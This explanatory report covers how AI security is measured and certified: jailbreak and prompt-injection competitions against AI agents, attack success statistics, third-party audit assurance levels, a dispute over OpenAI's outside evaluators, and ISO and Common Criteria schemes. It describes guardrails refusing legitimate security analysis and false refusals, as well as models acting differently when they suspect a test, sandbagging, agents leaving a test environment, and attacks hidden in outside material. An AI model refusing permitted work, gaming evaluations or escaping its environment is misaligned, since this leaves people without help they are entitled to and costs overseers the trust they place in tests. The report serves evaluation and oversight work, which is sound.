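Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true violation rate of 50 per cent and a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the average measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent. The problem is worse when violations are rare. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, and the judge catches 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, the measured rate is about 1.1 per cent. More than nine in ten of the flagged answers are harmless, so a person has to read them before the rate is published.

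A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, so testers should also measure false refusals. The hospital would have little use for a summariser that refused every letter mentioning an overdose. In security work, false refusals can hinder the response to an attack. ThreatDown describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use a leading commercial model to analyse the logs of a 2026 attack on its systems. The model's guardrails blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish the company's defenders from attackers, so the team switched to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. To measure such refusals, Scale Labs analysed 2,390 real interactions from a cyber-defence competition in which students were authorised to defend the systems they asked about.

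Finally, testers have to say whether their attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals reached in at least one of several attempts. Many researchers use the second measure. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method got a single try and its rival got 392. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The researchers also tested Llama 2, an older model, with 160 requests and no jailbreak. They drew 50 answers to each request, at a setting that makes answers more varied, and the model gave at least one forbidden answer to 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent. The two tests used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the success credited to clever technique may have come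 from repeated tries.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers pick 3,000 attacks at random from some large collection and none of them works. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1 per cent.

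The testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent, because any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 times in 100. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit, provided that none of them succeeded.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the rate | Successes a day at that rate, with a million attempts |
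|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 clean attempts can't distinguish zero from a rate that would mean 1,000 successes a day on a busy service. To rule out more than one a day, the testers would need about three million clean attempts. The bound also holds only if the judge catches every violation. If the judge misses half, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent.

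A single attacker with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per try has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A program can make that many tries in very little time. If the developer blocks the account after 20 tries, the chance drops to 2 per cent. Limits on repeated attempts can therefore protect a service more than a modest improvement in the model would.

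A developer that only counts refusals in a small test might see no failures and miss a risk that appears with more requests. Jones and colleagues instead measured how likely each request was to produce the forbidden content, including requests that the model nearly always refused. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of requests grew, so they could extend the curve to forecast the risk for larger numbers of requests. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

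These calculations assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones. That assumption fails when attackers adapt by reading each refusal, changing their approach and keeping whatever works. Suppose one wording in 10,000 works every time and the others never do. A random sample of 3,000 wordings has a 74 per cent chance of missing it, and the bound of 0.1 per cent would still be correct for the average wording. But anyone who finds the wording that works can succeed every time and post it for others to use.

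Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Running more of the old attacks would only have produced a tighter but equally misleading bound on the success rate. The time and money skilled people needed to find a universal jailbreak is a more informative measure of resistance to a determined attacker, though it also goes out of date when somebody publishes one.

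### Two competitions and a commercial test

The security company Gray Swan AI has run two large public competitions with AISI and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the second. In both, participants attacked AI agents that used simulated tools in scenarios such as shopping, healthcare and finance.

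| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded in the first competition and 3.2 per cent in the second. These rates are not directly comparable because the models and scenarios were different, and in most of the later scenarios an attack counted only if the model also hid it from the user. The first study reports an average rate of 12.7 per cent because it divides by user sessions instead of individual attempts.

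In the first competition, participants got every model to break its rules for every type of target behaviour. Automated judges decided most cases, and participants could appeal to human experts at AISI. Appeals can correct successes that a judge wrongly rejected, but participants have no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepts an attack. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, while direct requests succeeded in 5.7 per cent. The hospital's model is exposed to hidden attacks because it reads letters from outside senders. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. Most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 tries, and larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

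In the second competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The low rate for Opus 4.5 looks less reassuring because at least one attack worked against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

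When the organisers replayed the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 per cent of them worked on each of the other models. If the hospital bought a second model to check the first, it couldn't assume that an attack that worked on one would fail against the other.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so the rates are too high for most real attackers. But beginners made many of the attempts, and a skilled attacker would do better than the average. The developers whose models were tested helped sponsor the competitions, and some of their employees co-authored the second study. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which at least prevented them from favouring or avoiding a company. The organisers plan to publish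 quarterly updates from further competitions, which would be useful because developers have already replaced most of the models in these two.

Scale AI's test was simpler. In September 2026 the company gave six models 1,849 single-message requests for help with cyber misuse, all written by people. The requests covered eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44 per cent of the requests. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16 per cent, and the two best stayed below 1 per cent, or at most 18 violations each.

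A gap between 44 and 1 per cent is far too large to be chance, and the models can be compared fairly on these requests because the set was fixed. But Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model as attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code over a long conversation. This test used single messages, which couldn't be adapted after a refusal, so the results for the best models are weak evidence of what a patient expert could get from them. Scale also has a commercial interest in developers worrying about misuse, although its finding that some models perform very well doesn't obviously help its sales.

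For open-weight models, the score on such a test matters less than it seems. AISI points out that developers of these models cannot use many of the measures that closed developers use to detect and stop misuse. Once someone has downloaded the weights, no company can block that person's account or install a better filter.

A pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that isn't selling to developers, gives some support to Scale's finding that existing guardrails leave substantial gaps. Almost one-third of the models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, according to an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center in July 2026. This figure can't be compared with Scale's because the two tests differ in subject and scoring.

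### A model that suspects a test

A model might behave better when it is being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI covers the test in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from whether that recognition changes its behaviour. Anthropic's reviewers examined a model's internal activity in a set of behavioural tests, and in 43 per cent of the transcripts they linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a customer needs to know whether the model would have done something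 worse if it had thought the situation was real.

The effect on the statistics could be severe. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly whenever it does, only 300 of 3,000 clean attempts are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The model's own behaviour makes the test unrepresentative, even though no attacker has adapted, and more tests of the same kind would not help much.

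How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A tester's jailbreak looks much like a criminal's, so a model that refuses the tester because the request seems suspicious will probably refuse the criminal too. The results are harder to trust when the tester wants to know what the model does of its own accord, such as whether it would misuse a password it found during routine work. The real situation would involve no attacker and might give the model no reason to be suspicious.

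Developers can estimate the effect by giving a model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once made to look like ordinary work. If the model behaves worse in the second version, their other tests overstate how well it behaves. If it behaves the same, it may still have detected that the second version was a test. Records of real use offer a better comparison. With the patients' permission and the names removed, the developer could sample the hospital's past letters and check whether the model handled them as carefully as it did the tests.

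## How much an outside audit proves

The hospital can't rerun any of these tests. It learns about red-team exercises, nightly checks and jailbreak rates from the developer, which wants to keep it as a customer. An outside auditor can examine the evidence on the hospital's behalf, but auditors differ greatly in how much they see and how long they stay. A certificate therefore needs two ratings. One is for the strength of the defence, which RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) describe. The other is for assurance, the auditors' term for how sure an outsider can be that the defence is that strong.

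### Strength and assurance

Suppose two data centres compete for the hospital's business. The first claims SL4, meaning it would probably stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups (OC4). Its auditor read the security policies and accepted the company's answers. The second claims only SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), but its auditor spent months on site, sampled the access records and observed a red-team exercise.

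Suppose also that half of the facilities making each claim meet it, and that all of these pass their audits. How much a pass proves then depends on how many of the other half also pass. If the weak audit passes 80 per cent of them, the chance that a facility that passes meets the claim is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 56 per cent. If the strict audit passes only 5 per cent of them, the chance is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 95 per cent.

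To compare the two facilities, the hospital also needs to know how often each would stop an attack. Suppose a facility that actually meets SL4 stops 99 per cent of criminal operations and 95 per cent of state ones, one that actually meets SL3 stops 90 and 30 per cent, and one that falls short of the level it claims stops 20 and 5 per cent.

| | SL4 claim, weak audit | SL3 claim, strict audit |
|---|---|---|
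| Chance that the claim is true | 56% | 95% |
| Chance of stopping a criminal operation | 64% | 87% |
| Chance of stopping a state operation | 55% | 29% |

All the inputs are invented, but the example shows that a high level with a weak check can be worth less than a modest level with a good check. The hospital mainly fears blackmailers, so it should choose the second facility. A developer whose weights interest a foreign government would still do better with the first. If the first facility passed a strict audit, its figures would rise to 95 and 91 per cent without any change to its defences.

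### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for the second rating, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). The levels describe how much confidence an audit gives, independent of its verdict, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
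|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
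| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model in full; training data; any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware itself and short-notice visits | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or to break well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

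The developer's claim that only twelve employees can read the weights shows how the levels differ. At AAL-1, auditors would read the access policy and ask the head of security about it. They also run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and do limited red teaming. They can notice a glaring contradiction between policy and documents, but they will probably miss a thirteenth employee's account if no document mentions it.

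At AAL-2, the auditor would sample the access logs and ask engineers how they get into the storage system in practice. This would expose the thirteenth account if it appeared in the sample. Auditors also repeat some of the company's model evaluations, which can reveal that it published only the flattering results, and they look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They compare statistical signatures of the model's output to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers use. That would help the hospital, because many published tests cover a version it can't buy.

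At AAL-3, auditors could watch the access list change over several years and investigate anything odd. They would review major decisions as the company made them and track its use of computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as unaccounted-for chip time. Several audit firms would take part, and someone other than the company would have to pay them.

At AAL-4, the auditors would rely on records that the hardware signs, because they would no longer trust the software that writes the log. They would also take sample machines apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to staff who report theft or undeclared computing. Separate teams would check the same facts without sharing tools. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

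Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. One of the first examples, in their view, was the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They think that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but they call both dates uncertain.

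The main obstacle to the upper levels is establishing that nothing is missing. An auditor can check the documents it is given fairly quickly, but showing that they are complete is much harder. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone who carries model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which takes minutes and may leave no record.

The scale provides a useful vocabulary, though it was presented as a preliminary sketch. It ranks audits by inputs such as time, access and methods. Nobody has measured how often a company that falls short would still pass at each level, and the conclusion in the example of the two data centres depended on that rate. An oversight body could start to measure it by hiding known faults in a willing company's systems and counting how many the auditors report.

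A thorough audit can also omit simulated attacks. Like a management-system certificate, it then shows that staff follow the procedures but not that the procedures would stop a thief. Brundage and colleagues think active testing often assesses security better than a checklist does. They want the lead auditor to see the findings of any separate security tests, which would make a good red-team report part of the audit's evidence.

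### Why audit the whole company

The hospital uses one model and might want an audit of that model alone. Brundage and colleagues would audit the developer, because an auditor can be right about one model and still misjudge the risk, for example if that model is the developer's best-behaved product. Developers keep many models at once, including unreleased ones, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public service.

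An auditor may also test settings that the developer doesn't use in practice or soon changes. If the developer loosens a filter or gives the summariser a new tool, the risk changes even though the model stays the same. Safe components can also be unsafe when combined. For example, a model may refuse a harmful task in one conversation but complete it when the task is split into innocent-looking pieces across several.

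The most serious mistake in certifying security is to test a well-defended public gateway and ignore a poorly defended store of model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

They therefore want a lead auditor to combine evidence on the models and their software, the computing hardware, and the company's governance. The hardware evidence includes what the chips are doing, since a large unexplained workload may come from a model that nobody mentioned. The governance evidence includes who can approve a release and whether staff describe a habit of cutting corners. It also helps the auditor judge the other evidence, because a safety report deserves less trust if its writer's bonus depended on the launch date.

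On a fixed budget, though, an auditor who examines the whole company examines each part less closely. The hospital might learn more about the accuracy of its summaries from three weeks of testing on patients' letters than from three weeks of interviews at headquarters. Brundage and colleagues accept narrower audits if the report explains how the audited part relates to the whole. The case for a company-wide audit is much stronger when the concern is theft of the weights, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

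### Who pays, and who is qualified

Most organisations that assess frontier AI rely on a mix of philanthropic grants and payments from AI companies. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the findings, but recognise that this isn't enough. Companies also decide who gets access to their models, so even an unpaid charity may fear losing access to the next model if its report is harsh.

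Financial auditing has the same problem on a larger scale. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An AI auditor that earned its fees equally from six developers would get almost 17 per cent from each, and there are few frontier developers.

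Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred people working on outside assessments of frontier AI. Many other experts have worked for the developers and hold shares in them. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, so the proposal bars lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit and requires everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

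People with the expertise to recommend audits may also sell them. The AI security agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026 recommends specifications for red teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells both services, and two of the three founded the company and own shares in it. According to their disclosure, Irregular could benefit financially if readers adopt the recommendations. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the agenda's rankings. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, another area the agenda recommends strengthening.

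RAND managed these conflicts through peer review. The reviewers had no financial interest in the recommendations, and they read the full disclosure before they started. RAND asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the conflicted authors. This is a serious safeguard, but five of the authors did their work at RAND, so RAND had a stake in the paper's success.

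Brundage and colleagues have a similar conflict of interest. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would be obvious candidates for more work if audits became common. This doesn't show that the recommendations are wrong, but readers should look for support from people who wouldn't profit from them. The best evidence on paid auditors comes from outside AI.

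### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this arrangement in a two-year field experiment with 473 factories.

The researchers randomly divided the plants into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

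Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they invented numbers to suit their clients. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement relative to the differences between plants.

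Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the rules caused the change, because the two groups of plants were otherwise alike on average. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the central payment would have worked without the repeat measurements. A reformer who copied only the cheapest part might get a much smaller effect.

AI auditors face almost the same conflict of interest, and it may be worse for them because the company controls their access as well as their pay. Repeat measurements would help with only some AI audits. A second auditor can count the accounts that can read the model weights and catch a colleague who reported twelve when there were forty. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company has a healthy safety culture, so a different answer from the second is weak evidence that the first misreported.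 The new pay rules would therefore work best for claims that are easy to recheck.

The number of companies being audited also matters. With hundreds of plants, an auditor who offended one owner could expect to work mostly for others. Frontier AI has so few developers that an auditor will keep meeting the same ones, even if audits are assigned at random. An auditor who also hopes for consulting work or a job at one of these developers would still have a reason to be lenient.

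Gujarat's auditors were also measuring something technicians already knew how to measure. Their problem was mostly dishonesty, and better incentives are a good remedy for that. AI auditors may miss a flaw because nobody yet knows how to find it, and paying them from a pool won't help. Finally, the plants cut their emissions under a regulator that received the reports and could punish violations. More truthful reports about an AI developer might change its behaviour much less if nobody had the power to act on them.

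### Proposed remedies

The experiment most directly supports central payment as a remedy. Brundage and colleagues list several possible funders, including a regulator's fund, an industry levy, insurers, and business customers in high-stakes fields. They see particular merit in payment by regulators or insurers. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate report. However, it cares mainly about losses it has agreed to cover, and some insurers already exclude harm from AI. An insurer might therefore pay for a careful audit of the hospital's privacy risk but ignore the risk that a foreign state steals the weights, since nobody would file a claim for that theft. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence on which would work best.

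Another remedy is to separate auditing from consulting. A firm that designs a developer's access controls and later audits them has to criticise its own work. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between the two activities, public registers of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These rules would leave fewer qualified auditors in an already small field. A specialist who has just left a developer's security team may be the best person to examine another team's work, so the proposal would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor with no such ties.

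Financial regulators use rotation to limit how long an auditor can stay with a client. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions, and US rules require the lead partner to change after five. A new auditor has less reason to defend old judgements and may notice what the last one stopped questioning. But the new auditor needs time to learn how the company works, and AAL-3 depends on people who have watched the company for years. Changing the lead auditor while keeping the specialist teams would probably preserve more of that knowledge than changing the whole firm.

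Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron. It would be a non-profit that could pay staff more than a government does, and a government would approve its standards. It would inspect audits, accredit auditors, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. To test an audit, it could give a second auditor the same access and compare the conclusions. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but a second audit would cost far more than a second chimney reading.

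The proposal includes protections against capture, in which the industry gains control of its overseer. Many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, its funding would come from several sources, and more than one government could appoint and remove board members. But such a body needs legislation, which takes time, and would have to recruit inspectors from the same few hundred specialists. It would also need standards to inspect against, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are not yet agreed criteria that are detailed enough for frontier AI. Until then, they hope customers, investors and insurers will press companies to publish precise claims that credible auditors can check.

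### Cost, secrets and people

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. Several million dollars a year is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a single model. The cost matters more to a small company, which might cancel a product because it can't afford even an AAL-1 audit. The fee also excludes the time of the engineers who answer the auditors' questions and who would often otherwise be repairing flaws.

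The danger to secrets is more serious. At AAL-3, auditors from several firms would have full access to every model, and a state could bribe or blackmail any of them. A company could therefore lower its security level by raising its assurance level. An auditor who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

Other industries have partial solutions. During a merger, a separate "clean team" can study a rival's secrets and report only its conclusions to the people who run the business. AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises, using monitored computers and under a strict agreement about what they can take away. Software can also let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. OpenMined, which develops such software, has tried it with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems outside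 normal use. To answer a question like how many employees can read the weights, an auditor needs the access records but not the weights themselves.

The shortage of auditors will probably limit audits for longer than cost will. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, accrediting specialists in fields such as information security, and letting large accountancy firms subcontract to small AI evaluators. They also warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply would encourage corner-cutting. A government that wanted rapid coverage might get many AAL-1 reports from auditors who had only just learned the checklist, and the hospital would see little difference between these reports and good ones.

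### Contact with an evaluator at OpenAI

An audit also depends on employees being willing to talk to the auditor. This became a public dispute at OpenAI in 2026. The company had asked METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

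OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct without giving specific reasons or linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

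The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the investigation had no precedent, that the company was still writing its rules as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood.

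The other two cases had less to do with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping advanced models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to end this access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's models.

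Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more sensitive information, and a company has to be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, even when they share them with an auditor. But if the rules were unclear, as the researchers say, other employees will reasonably conclude that it is safest to tell auditors very little. AAL-2 depends on interviews about how people really work, so such caution would weaken later audits even if every dismissal was justified. Written rules about what employees may share and a protected route for complaints would help both the company and its auditors.

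The letter also expressed the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire would work inside OpenAI. The researchers had more reason to worry about restrictions. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive.

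The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are unusually informative about how independent an outside audit can be. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many past test transcripts and written arguments that the models are safe, though Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and the workspace. OpenAI also approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce controls its own report, but can't publish results about internal-only models. It will list which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

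Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. That is two person-years of work on one question at one company. Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff in late 2025, so six people would have been roughly a third of the organisation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence, but the possibility that a client might buy its auditor creates a much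 larger conflict of interest than any fee would.

On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, Apollo's project comes close to AAL-2 in length and in much of its access, though only for one kind of risk. Transluce's project is nearer to AAL-1 in length but goes deeper into the company's records than most earlier work. Both improve on the practice of 2025. However, the first assessments focus on the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them, so the hospital will learn little from them about whether a thief could copy the weights or read its letters.

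Apollo's terms also limit how its assessors can use what employees tell them. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo may publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and careless remarks, but when an employee gives a warning, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

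## What existing certification schemes certify

Few customers read a vendor's full audit report, and they are more likely to see a row of badges on its website. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page has a section headed "Our accreditations" that lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, five ISO standards, the payment-card industry's security rules, and Level 1 of STAR, a cloud-security registry. The STAR badge is labeled "Self-Assessment", meaning OpenAI did that assessment itself. None of these is strictly an accreditation, a term that applies only to bodies that test or certify others.

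A certificate may cover how a company is managed, a product, a service, or the competence of security testers. A buyer who confuses these may believe that someone has tested the model by attacking it, when an auditor has only checked that the company has a procedure for testing it.

### Management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to handle the risks of its AI. According to ISO, its core components include risk and impact assessment, transparency, data protection, AI security and continual improvement. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply the standard, so both the developer and the hospital could hold a certificate.

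The standard requires a company to identify its own risks and decide how to treat them. The company must also compare its controls with a list in an annex and justify leaving any out. The standard doesn't name an attacker or set a maximum attack success rate. A developer that thought a foreign state was unlikely to steal its weights could therefore accept the risk and still conform, as long as it followed its procedure and recorded the decision.

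The certifier's auditors review the company's documents, then visit to interview people and read records, but they don't attack any systems. According to the training company AI CERTs, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can have a narrow scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained its certificate in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; an office assistant; a tool for reading documents; and a tool for transcribing speech. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. None of the four services rents out bare accelerators, so a developer training a model on Amazon's machines could not have relied on that certificate for its cluster. AWS also warns on its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page that customers are not automatically certified by association.

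Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, adding requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. These cover auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the time an audit should take. Anthropic (2025) had announced its certificate from Schellman six months earlier. The US accreditation body ANAB had accredited Schellman, and the certificate was valid under existing general rules for certifiers, but it predated the detailed rules on what an AI auditor must know.

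In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to completing the British accreditation body UKAS's pilot, and twelve more were applying. The standards company BSI was the first to receive UKAS accreditation for this work. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) reports that the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, had also approved BSI.

It is hard to say how many organisations hold an ISO 42001 certificate. DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, a certifier's guide, says only that the number is growing. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for sixteen management-system standards, but not for this one. It counts 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for managing information security, covering 179,877 sites. That averages fewer than two sites per certificate, so a customer of a company with many data centres should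 check which ones the company's certificate lists.

### Products

Evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, includes attacking the product. The manufacturer writes a security target, which sets out what the product protects, which threats it should resist and the assumptions made about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory examines the design and tries to break the product. A certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

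The European form of the scheme, the EUCC, has been open to manufacturers since February 2025. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* page describes it as voluntary and based on an evaluation framework that 17 EU countries already used. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and a certificate normally lasts up to five years.

The Common Criteria also have a way of defining the attacker. Evaluators give each successful attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Under the general scoring table in version 3.1 of the evaluation method, an attack might score

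An attack that requires one expert (6 points), up to a month (4), sensitive design information (7), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4) scores 22 points.

A score from 20 to 24 means the attack requires "high" attack potential. A product vulnerable to such an attack would fail the most demanding vulnerability test, which requires resistance to attackers with high potential, but could pass the second most demanding, which requires resistance only to attackers with "moderate" potential.

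A product can receive the top rating even if attacks that score 25 or more, classed as "beyond high", would defeat it. An attack that needs several kinds of expert (8 points) and more than six months (19 points) already scores 27. A state-sponsored OC4 team, with 100 people and a year to work, could therefore break a product that has the top rating. The certificate is still useful against states, because they also use low-effort attacks when those work, and the laboratory will have looked for them.

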